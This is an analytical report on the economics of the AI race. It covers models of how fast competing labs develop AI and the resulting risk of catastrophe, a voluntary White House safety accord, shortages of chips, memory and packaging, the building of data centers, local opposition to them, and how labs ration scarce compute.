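Real publication is much less complete. Even a short delay gives the lab that made the discovery a head start, and foreign rivals can use published findings too. Developers of open-weight models can keep the underlying research private until release, and often afterwards. Gan also assumes that contributing research is free and affects a lab only through timing and danger. If it were expensive, labs might leave the work to one another and go more slowly than they would choose together.

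A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab. Its rivals can improve their odds of winning without speeding up. In Gan's main scenario, they slow down somewhat too, but not nearly as much.

| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all labs adopted the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
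| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case, a lab that limits itself alone achieves less than a third of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to every lab. At a research share of 0.06%, by the formulas above, that lab would arrive 49 months after its rivals and have about a 1% chance of winning the prize. If the prize were smaller relative to the value of a surviving lab, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up instead of slowing down too. OpenAI did unilaterally stop some of its work in 2026, but for no more than two weeks at a time.

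A leader with a large enough head start has more freedom to slow down. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the same model of development to two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its early progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

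If both countries pause, each can inspect the other, but as their compute grows, a secret advance could succeed in less time, so inspections must become more frequent. In Gan's example, the agreement can last almost 19 months before the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth.

### The White House accord

Six companies made a joint promise on September 29, 2026. Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Each company agreed to four layers of safety control:

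- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It leaves open the possibility of later legislation but contains no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

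Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its own research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. Turning the four layers into law would make the audits compulsory but would not change that incentive. A voluntary promise to go slower would also fail, since each lab would benefit from breaking it.

The audits could still make AI safer by leading labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised the share of its compute devoted to safety research from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Racing labs would respond to the extra protection by putting the other 75% of their compute into capability research. With a common rule on speed as well, the probability would fall to 4%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, Gan finds that faster racing would cancel 26% to 34% of the gain.

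The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They would be the natural parties to an agreement on speed, but competitors who jointly slow their product development could face antitrust objections. Gan thinks the law could treat rules on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, although the model can't show that an exemption would be harmless.

The competition for capital and customers continued on the day of the signing. Basu reports that OpenAI presented new products, including a personal assistant, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Such a delay is probably easier for a company while private investors are still willing to fund it.

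### Weaknesses in Gan's model

Gan took the 18-month racing time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and forecasts, rather than estimating it from data. The three labs and the 75% probability of catastrophe come from the same example. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes competing labs put exactly 50% of their compute into capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, but it can't be evidence that real labs would.

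For some plausible inputs, no value of κ produces the 50% share: when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. In the low-risk case, waiting adds so little safety that labs would go past 50% even without a prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. Gan replies that the probability during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. That is reasonable, but there is no way to check with the model how much higher it should be.

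The benefit of delay also depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this in these terms. If labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to danger, and they would not choose it either as competitors or under a common rule. Gan's main scenario assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the probability after the pause were above about 49%, the model could no longer reproduce the 50% share.

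The labs in the model get no value from serving customers, so four racing labs, or three labs with a 25% safety share, can stop serving them altogether. Real labs depend on revenue to pay for their next models, so they would not go nearly that far. But a better model also brings in more customers, which is another reason to hurry. Including revenue in the model could therefore make the race slower or faster.

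In the model, compute also doubles every six months whatever the labs do. But investors pay for that growth because they expect better models and more revenue soon, so they would probably pay for less under a rule that nearly halted capability research. If compute doubled only once a year and the research share stayed at 0.06%, the takeoff period would last about 115 months instead of 69. Gan's comparison may therefore understate how much a common rule would slow development.

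### When rivals can hold back

Each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole period and can't respond to what its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any moment, and they find that restraint sometimes lasts without a government to enforce it. Safety advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety. The outcome depends on four quantities:

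- λ, lambda, is the risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant rate.
- g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed.
- α, alpha, is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit.
- β, beta, is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

The last column uses values from one of their examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½.

| Risk of racing | What the firms do | In the example |
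|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g) × (α − β) | They race, and lasting restraint breaks down | below 0.5 |
| λ between the two limits | Either racing or restraint can last | 0.5 to 1 |
| λ above (1 − g) × α | Restraint can last, but constant racing can't | above 1 |

In the middle range, both firms do better if both hold back, but neither can make that happen alone. In the example, where λ is 0.9, a firm with a small lead over a rival that never slows down gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396 if it first waits for the rival to catch up. Restraint works only if each firm expects the other to hold back too, and racing resumes if either one stops doing so. The firms also have to start early enough. If AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader loses too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

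Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Gan about very dangerous races. In Gan's model, labs race at full speed even when that brings a 75% probability of catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, constant racing becomes unprofitable when the risk is high enough. The difference comes largely from what slowing down achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that slows down while its rival is behind can eliminate the risk for a while, and the rival can see this and respond. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down reduces only its own part of the danger, and its rivals never adjust their speed once the race has started.

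Real labs can change their plans within weeks, as OpenAI did when it declared a code red, but they can't see most of what their rivals are developing. Fudenberg and Koh find that this secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm can race unnoticed until its new models become public, and by then it has built a lead its rival may never close. In the middle range, restraint fails if racing takes too long to discover.

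Outside evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten that delay, so audits might slow the race even without a limit on the pace of development. The White House accord requires outside audits but doesn't require companies to publish the results, so it would need a publication requirement to have this effect.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information increases the danger appears to contradict this. In their model, teams decide only once how much safety to give up, so learning that a rival is close can only affect that decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use the same information to detect a broken promise and respond to it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the labs have an understanding to protect. Without one, more openness about a close race could make them hurry.

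In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) examine how the number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects the danger it poses. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, which increases the danger if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

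This supports Gan's main result that more labs make the race faster, although each new lab in Gan's model also brings more compute. Gan's model fixes the share of compute used for safety. If labs could choose that share, they would move compute from customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, competition directly reduces safety effort, which is closer to the reports that OpenAI shortened its safety tests.

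Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In all three models, however, the firms compete with resources or a top speed that the race can't increase. The models leave out that real labs respond to rivals partly by raising money and ordering more chips.

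## Chips and memory: how demand expands supply, and where it stalls

A lab or cloud company can order more chips within days of a rival's launch, but only a few manufacturers can fill the order, and they need years to add a factory. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) finds that most of the extra spending on data centers has gone to six suppliers: Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC.

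### From wafer to server

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the AI chips in American data centers but don't manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, prints the processors on silicon wafers, thin discs that it later cuts into pieces called dies. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced processor manufacturing. The industry labels each manufacturing generation in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Most AI chips sold in 2025 came from the 5nm generation, and their successors are moving to 3nm.

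SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack layers of DRAM, the working memory in every computer, so that data can reach the processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC then places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

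TSMC makes a chip's processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then mount the finished chips on boards, add networking, power supplies and cooling, and assemble the boards into racks of servers. Even with spare capacity at every step, a new order would therefore take about four months to become a chip, and longer to become a working server.

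Memory has become the most expensive part of the chip. Epoch AI estimated the four designers' component costs for each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

| Component | Share of cost, first quarter of 2024 | Share of cost, fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

If the errors in all the cost estimates pushed memory's share in the same direction, it could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% at the end of 2025. Part of the increase comes from more memory rather than higher prices. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the earlier H200. The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase.

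These are the designers' costs, and buyers pay much more. Epoch AI puts all AI chip purchases in 2025 at $196 billion, so HBM made up roughly 15% of what buyers paid. The rest covered the other components, the designers' research and Nvidia's large profit margin.

### Which step limits output

In 2025 the four designers used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Doubling their output of the same chips would have taken about 24% of the wafers. TSMC could have supplied those by redirecting about one in seven of the wafers that went to makers of phones, PCs and other products, if the AI companies had offered more money. But doubling output would also have taken more than 180% of the world's HBM and packaging, so however much they offered, output could grow only as fast as suppliers of those two inputs expanded.

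AI companies' high share of HBM and CoWoS use doesn't by itself prove a shortage. Manufacturers make these packages almost entirely for AI, so AI companies would take most of them even in a glut. Better evidence is that suppliers had sold out and customers still wanted more.

The worst shortage has moved from one production step to another. Packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. The investment bank Mizuho expects 140,000 in 2026, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Building a memory factory takes much longer.

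By late 2026, memory was the clearest limit. SK hynix told investors in October that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Some of them, reportedly including Nvidia, plan to use stacks of 8 memory layers instead of 12. According to 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, SK hynix said these customers want to spread limited memory over more chips. That would make little sense if processors or packaging were scarcer than memory, because the customers would have nothing to attach the extra stacks to.

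More memory alone would not have increased production much. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC was short of 3nm and 2nm wafers as well as packaging in the third quarter. AI designers also have less room to outbid phone makers than the 12% figure for 2025 suggests. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, other server processors and networking chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphones brought in 21%.

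### How orders become factories

A shortage first raises prices, which gives suppliers the money to expand. SK hynix's revenue rose 328% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and 80% of that revenue was operating profit, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) puts Micron's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, at 87%. Samsung's chip division earned an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won, or about $80 billion, in the third quarter. The memory makers can therefore pay for factories from their profits, while the labs that need the memory still depend on investors.

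Prices could fall again before a new factory opens, so suppliers ask their customers to share the risk. SK hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts set a price range and require deposits. SK hynix says it has effectively sold out of DRAM and HBM through 2029, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. That claim includes purchases still under negotiation, not just signed contracts.

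Samsung has signed long-term memory contracts with 10 large customers and is negotiating with 10 more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. The company wants such contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity in 2030.

Micron has gone furthest in making customers commit. By the end of September, it had signed 26 "take-or-pay" agreements, which oblige customers to pay for an agreed amount of memory even if they no longer want it. The agreements cover about $150 billion of future sales, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Customers have backed them with financial commitments of $32 billion, about 21% of the sales covered, mostly in cash deposits. Micron says that even at the contracts' minimum prices, its profit margins would be higher than at the peak of any earlier boom.

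Epoch AI cites reports that major customers have even offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, including the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML. A customer that pays for a production line takes on much of the risk that has kept the supplier from building it.

The four manufacturers have all planned large expansions.

| Company | Latest spending plan | New capacity |
|---|---|---|
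| TSMC | $60–64 billion in 2026 | 3nm factories in Taiwan (first half of 2027 and first half of 2028), Arizona (third quarter of 2027) and Japan (2028) |
| Samsung | 84.4 trillion won (about $63 billion) in 2026, 91% of it for chips | first processor factory in Taylor, Texas, now receiving equipment |
| SK hynix | much more in 2027 than in 2026, no total given | M15X factory at full capacity by the end of 2026, first Yongin factory expanding output in 2027 |
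| Micron | about $25 billion in the half-year from September 2026, then more | factories in Idaho and Taiwan (mid-2027), Japan and a second in Idaho (mid-2028) |

Samsung's total is 60% higher than in 2025. TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction, according to the transcript of its October earnings call on Wallstreetcn. It normally stops adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reaches its original target, but it is making an exception for 3nm because of demand. TSMC is also converting 5nm equipment to make 3nm chips, which adds capacity faster than building a new factory.

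### Why suppliers hold back

A manufacturer that approves a factory in late 2026 has to guess what customers will want in 2028 and for many years after. Memory makers have often guessed wrong, building during a boom and then selling into a glut. Samsung's chip division was still losing money in the third quarter of 2023, according to results published by TechPowerUp. Three years later, the division earned almost all of Samsung's record profit.

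The memory makers are limiting their risk by building in stages. Micron expects to put nearly half of its fiscal 2027 capital spending into buildings, up from about a third the year before, according to *美光：2027年近半资本开支盖厂房，位元供给增速仍只有20%出头* (李, 2026). It will install equipment as customers need it. SK hynix is putting up the frames of its new factories early but will open the cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where it makes chips, one at a time. This gets the slowest part of the job done in case demand holds up, and if demand weakens, the companies will have some empty buildings but won't have bought all of the machines.

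The companies have the cash to invest more than they do. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, more than Samsung's capital spending that year. TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 revenue growth to about 44% in October but left its spending plan unchanged. On average, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected TSMC to spend $75 billion in 2027, about 21% more than the midpoint of its 2026 plan, while SK hynix expects the large cloud companies' capital spending to grow by more than 60% in 2027.

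TSMC sent its own teams to check construction and power supplies at American data centers to find out whether its customers could use the chips they ordered. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the results were good.

Faster investment would not have produced much more memory right away. Each new generation of HBM uses more wafer area to store the same amount of data, and manufacturing improvements no longer offset this as easily as they used to. Micron expects the world's memory supply, measured in bits, to grow only a little over 20% a year in 2027 and 2028, even with the new factories. TSMC also says chipmaking equipment is in short supply. Decisions made years ago therefore largely determine how much memory buyers can get in 2027, and suppliers' current caution will matter more from 2028.

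Memory makers have some reason to doubt the size of the orders. In October 2025 SK hynix said that OpenAI's request alone was more than twice the world's HBM production capacity, measured in wafers, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). OpenAI had signed only a letter of intent, a much weaker commitment than a take-or-pay contract. A buyer who expects to receive half of what it asks for may ask for twice what it needs. If several buyers do this, the shortage will look much larger than it is.

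Suppliers benefit when customers believe a shortage will last. SK hynix predicted in October 2025 that HBM would stay scarce through 2027, The Asia Business Daily reported. A year later it extended its forecast of a memory shortage to 2030. Samsung expects supply to remain tight in 2028. TSMC's Wei said in July that the shortfall in advanced processor capacity was bigger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews.

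The deposits show that at least some of the demand is serious, because buyers rarely put down billions of dollars for memory they don't expect to use. But the deposits don't guarantee that AI companies will still have the money in 2029. Prices had also begun to level off by late 2026. Micron reported that DRAM prices were rising only slightly in the fourth quarter, and contract prices for NAND, the flash memory that keeps data when the power is off, were falling slightly.

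### Who gets the scarce parts

Part of AI's growing supply would otherwise go to other buyers. Memory makers can shift production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which makes DRAM scarcer and more expensive for phone and PC makers. TSMC said in October that higher component prices were hurting consumer markets. If a phone maker responds by selling fewer phones or putting less memory in each, that leaves more for data centers.

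This shift has limits, because a shortage of ordinary DRAM makes ordinary DRAM more profitable too. SK hynix and Micron both said that higher HBM prices for 2027 would narrow the gap between the profits on HBM and on ordinary DRAM, which means ordinary DRAM had been more profitable in 2026. AI companies had to offer more for HBM to give memory makers a reason to keep producing it.

Cloud companies also design their own chips to secure more supply. Amazon's chip division, Annapurna, has recently obtained more of TSMC's 3nm capacity, although Nvidia and Apple still take the largest shares. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their total computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s because the newer chips were also more powerful.

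Cloud companies that design their own chips avoid paying Nvidia's margin, but they still face shortages, because Google's and Amazon's chips need the same kinds of wafers, memory and packaging as Nvidia's. When TSMC gives more 3nm wafers to one designer, it has fewer for the others until it opens another factory.

The US government has also restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and it extended the controls to HBM at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks, worth $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, before the new rules effectively closed that market. The four American designers' share of the world's HBM jumped in the following quarter. The controls gave them a one-time increase in available memory without any new factories.

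### How much of the extra spending bought more compute

Most of the recent growth in memory sales has come from higher prices. In October 2025 SK hynix expected to ship a little over 20% more DRAM in 2026, according to The Star's *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (2025). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.28 times as high as a year earlier. If shipments grew by 20%, the average price must have risen by a factor of about 3.6:

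4.28 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 3.6

This estimate is rough because SK hynix also sells flash memory, has been selling more of its expensive products, and may have shipped more than it planned. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*, reports that the company expected DRAM shipments to rise by about 25% in the fourth quarter alone. But even if its shipments had doubled over the year, its average price would still have more than doubled.

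SK hynix, Samsung's memory business and Micron together took in nearly $240 billion in their latest quarters. Six large buyers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX) were spending about $250 billion a quarter on all their capital projects, according to Klein. Memory is only one part of a data center, so phone makers, PC makers and other customers must have supplied a large share of the memory makers' revenue.

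Even so, memory shortages were forcing the cloud companies to raise their spending plans, according to TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026). Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion and attributed $25 billion of that, or 13%, to higher component costs. If the same share applied to the nine cloud companies that TrendForce tracks, higher component costs would account for about $126 billion of their 2026 spending, which is about a quarter of the $492 billion increase since 2025.

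A second estimate uses the usual trends, with compute sold growing about 2.5-fold a year and a dollar buying 45% more of it. Starting from the $465 billion that the nine companies spent in 2025, buying 2.5 times as much compute in 2026 should have cost:

$465 billion × 2.5 ÷ 1.45 ≈ $802 billion

TrendForce expects them to spend $957 billion. The $155 billion difference is nearly a third of the increase. The result depends heavily on how much more compute the companies bought.

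| Growth in compute bought | Cost at the usual rate of improvement | Extra spending | Share of the $492 billion increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | $738 billion | $219 billion | 45% |
| 2.5-fold | $802 billion | $155 billion | 32% |
| 2.8-fold | $898 billion | $59 billion | 12% |

The second estimate counts all capital spending as chip purchases. Some of the extra money went into buildings or advance payments to suppliers, which will provide computing power later. The companies also account for only part of the world's chip purchases. The 32% is therefore better treated as the combined effect of everything that made a dollar buy less compute than usual, including higher component prices.

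The two estimates measure different things, but both suggest that higher costs absorbed roughly a quarter to a third of the 2026 increase. The companies' $957 billion still bought about two and a half times as much compute as in 2025, but it would have bought about three times as much without the higher costs.

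## Data centers and cloud capacity: construction, rationing and reallocation

AI chips need a data center with enough electricity to run them. A one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so a lab that runs short of compute this month can't fix the shortage by building another. It has to limit customers' usage, take chips from its own researchers, or rent existing capacity from another company.

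### What a one-gigawatt data center needs

OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, will occupy 875 acres and use about as much electricity as Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. About 3,000 people were working on the site in July 2025.

Developers choose data center sites mainly for their power supply. Distance from users matters little, because a signal travels from Texas to Tokyo in about a twentieth of a second, while a model can take ten seconds to write a long answer. Companies have planned many of the largest American sites for Texas, the Midwest and the South, where natural gas is plentiful and regulation is lighter.

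A data center can take electricity from the grid, generate its own, or both. Stargate Abilene starts on its own gas turbines and adds a grid connection later. Data centers also need backup generators, which usually burn diesel. The plans for one of Anthropic's sites include 238 backup generators. Diesel can't be the main source of power because federal law sets strict permit requirements for sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. A gigawatt of diesel generators could pass that limit within hours.

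The buildings need unusual cooling systems. One rack of 72 Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, so a gigawatt can run at most 10,000 such racks. Fans can't remove that much heat from a rack, so liquid flows through metal plates attached to the chips and carries the heat to chillers outside.

Epoch AI combines the $38 billion up-front cost with the $0.9 billion yearly operating cost by converting the up-front cost into a yearly charge that includes the cost of capital. The charge is 24% of the purchase price for servers and networking, which wear out or become outdated quickly, and 13% for buildings. Including operating costs, the total is about $8.5 billion a year.

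| Part of the cost | Paid up front | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $24 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Buildings, substations and cabling | $14 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and other running costs | – | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion |

The electricity figure assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, that cooling and other systems add 14%, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

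1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion a year

Electricity is a small part of a data center's cost, but the center can't earn anything without it. If a finished center waits a month for its grid connection, the owner loses about $630 million in capital costs. Paying twice the grid price for electricity would cost about $590 million extra over a year. A developer can therefore save money by installing expensive gas turbines if they let the center open even a month or two sooner. Ordering servers later could also reduce the loss, but the developer might then wait longer for scarce chips.

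The yearly cost also depends on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI estimates it at $13 billion if servers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. A shortage lets owners keep renting out old chips, which lowers the yearly cost.

### Which step causes the most delay

The two-year construction time comes from Epoch AI, which uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track each site from land clearing to its first power and then to one gigawatt. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is finished, because workers still have to install and connect the racks.

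Some developers have built much faster. xAI reportedly finished its first Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years. That site has a capacity of only about a third of a gigawatt, but xAI planned to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt within 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). By November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest known AI data center, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. All of OpenAI's data centers together had only slightly more at the end of 2025.

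Getting power probably causes the most delay, although the evidence is indirect. Colossus 1 shows that a company can put up buildings and install servers in far less than two years. xAI may have saved time there by running gas turbines before it had permits for them. Other developers also build their own power plants, which would make little sense if they could get a large grid connection quickly.

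The United States has enough electricity overall for AI data centers, but the difficulty is delivering a gigawatt to one place on time. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of the country's generating capacity, compared with about half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

Local opposition became a more serious obstacle in November 2026. On election day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Only Harwood, North Dakota, sided with the industry. In the other places, voters banned data centers or stopped planned ones, as Mahoney reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Of all voters, 77% opposed the developments.

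That percentage probably overstates opposition nationwide. Citizens, rather than elected officials, proposed more than half of the measures, so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organized. But the opponents' success could encourage people in other towns to propose similar measures.

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters objected to higher electricity bills, land use and the loss of local control. In late 2025, AI data centers used only about 1% of American electricity, much less than lighting or air conditioning. But Epoch AI thought their share could reach 5% in 2027, and that they could already have significant effects in places with little power to spare.

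Local bans will have little effect on the compute available in 2027, because developers started most of that year's large data centers in 2025. They matter more for sites that would have opened in late 2028 or later. A developer can often move to another town, but it loses the time it spent acquiring land and permits.

A statewide restriction would be harder to avoid, especially in Texas. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. A hypothetical 6% tax on servers and networking would add about $1.5 billion, or 4%, to the cost of a one-gigawatt center. Many developers would probably pay the tax, but a moratorium wouldn't give them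 that option.

### What cloud companies can't deliver

Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts grew by 73% in a year, to $677 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). Its quarterly cloud revenue grew by 30%, to $63.9 billion. At that level of revenue, Microsoft would need more than two and a half years to deliver what customers have already ordered.

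This backlog doesn't directly measure the shortage, because some contracts are for services customers don't want until later years and the total covers more than AI. New orders were also 12% lower than a year earlier, when Microsoft signed an unusually large contract, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that engineers had found ways to use processors and storage more efficiently. Microsoft gave the freed capacity to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and still couldn't meet demand. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company's capital spending for the quarter was below its forecast of more than $50 billion, partly because of the same late deliveries that it blamed for the cut in its annual plan. The lower spending was a sign of slow construction rather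 than weak demand.

Google Cloud's operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Profit rose from about 24% of revenue to 36%. Higher prices during a shortage may explain some of the increase, but a cloud business can also become more profitable simply by growing.

Cloud companies with too little capacity have to choose among their customers. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, criticized cloud businesses that depend on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you". He said Microsoft would still serve very large buyers if the price was right, but would otherwise wait and build a broader business. A lab that wants more of Microsoft's capacity therefore has to offer enough to compete with thousands of smaller customers.

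### Why agents use so much capacity

A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole request at once, at a rate limited by computing speed. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model and its stored record of the earlier text from memory, so memory speed is usually the limit. Agents build up long records as they work, so each token they write takes more chip time.

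Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the newest Nvidia chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute.

| Type of use | Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens all the chips could write per second |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 8,000 | 20 billion |
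| Typical coding agent | 25,000 | 6 billion |
| Long agent session | 128,000 | 500 million |

The same chips can generate only one fortieth as much text in long agent sessions as in general use. A lab whose customers switch from chatbots to agents can therefore run out of capacity even without new customers.

Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. For the highest figure, it assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses as much as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers. Demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to supply was growing 2.9-fold a year. For typical coding agents, supply would fall short within about five months under the high estimate but last more than three years under the low one.

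The shortages in spring 2026 fit the high estimate better. But prices also affect demand, and a lab that planned badly can run short while other companies have spare chips.

### How labs ration compute

Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth in the first quarter, but grew at the 80-fold annual rate that Dario Amodei mentioned in May. Usage therefore tripled in three months instead of rising by the planned 78%, and by the end of the quarter customers wanted about 68% more than Anthropic had prepared for.

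Anthropic responded by limiting subscribers' usage at peak hours and encouraging them to work at other times. A lab needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some are idle at night. Moving work from the afternoon to the night lets the lab serve more people with the same chips, but it doesn't help customers who need an answer immediately.

Companies can also send easy requests to smaller models. Microsoft says 90% of questions to its Copilot assistant now go through an automatic mode that chooses a model by quality, speed and cost. Customers may prefer this even when there is no shortage, since a small model often answers faster. When large models are scarce, this routing also reserves them for the work that needs them most.

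Labs can also pay more for capacity. The roughly 30% rise in hourly chip rental prices in 2026 leads some users to give up capacity, but the world's supply won't grow until more chips are built. In April, Anthropic agreed to large expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. Much of that capacity will arrive over several years, but Anthropic needed more within weeks.

### Anthropic rents from a competitor

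On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of the Colossus 1 data center from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. The agreement gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month, according to the announcement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That was a quarter of what Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025, and it arrived far sooner than a new data center could have been built.

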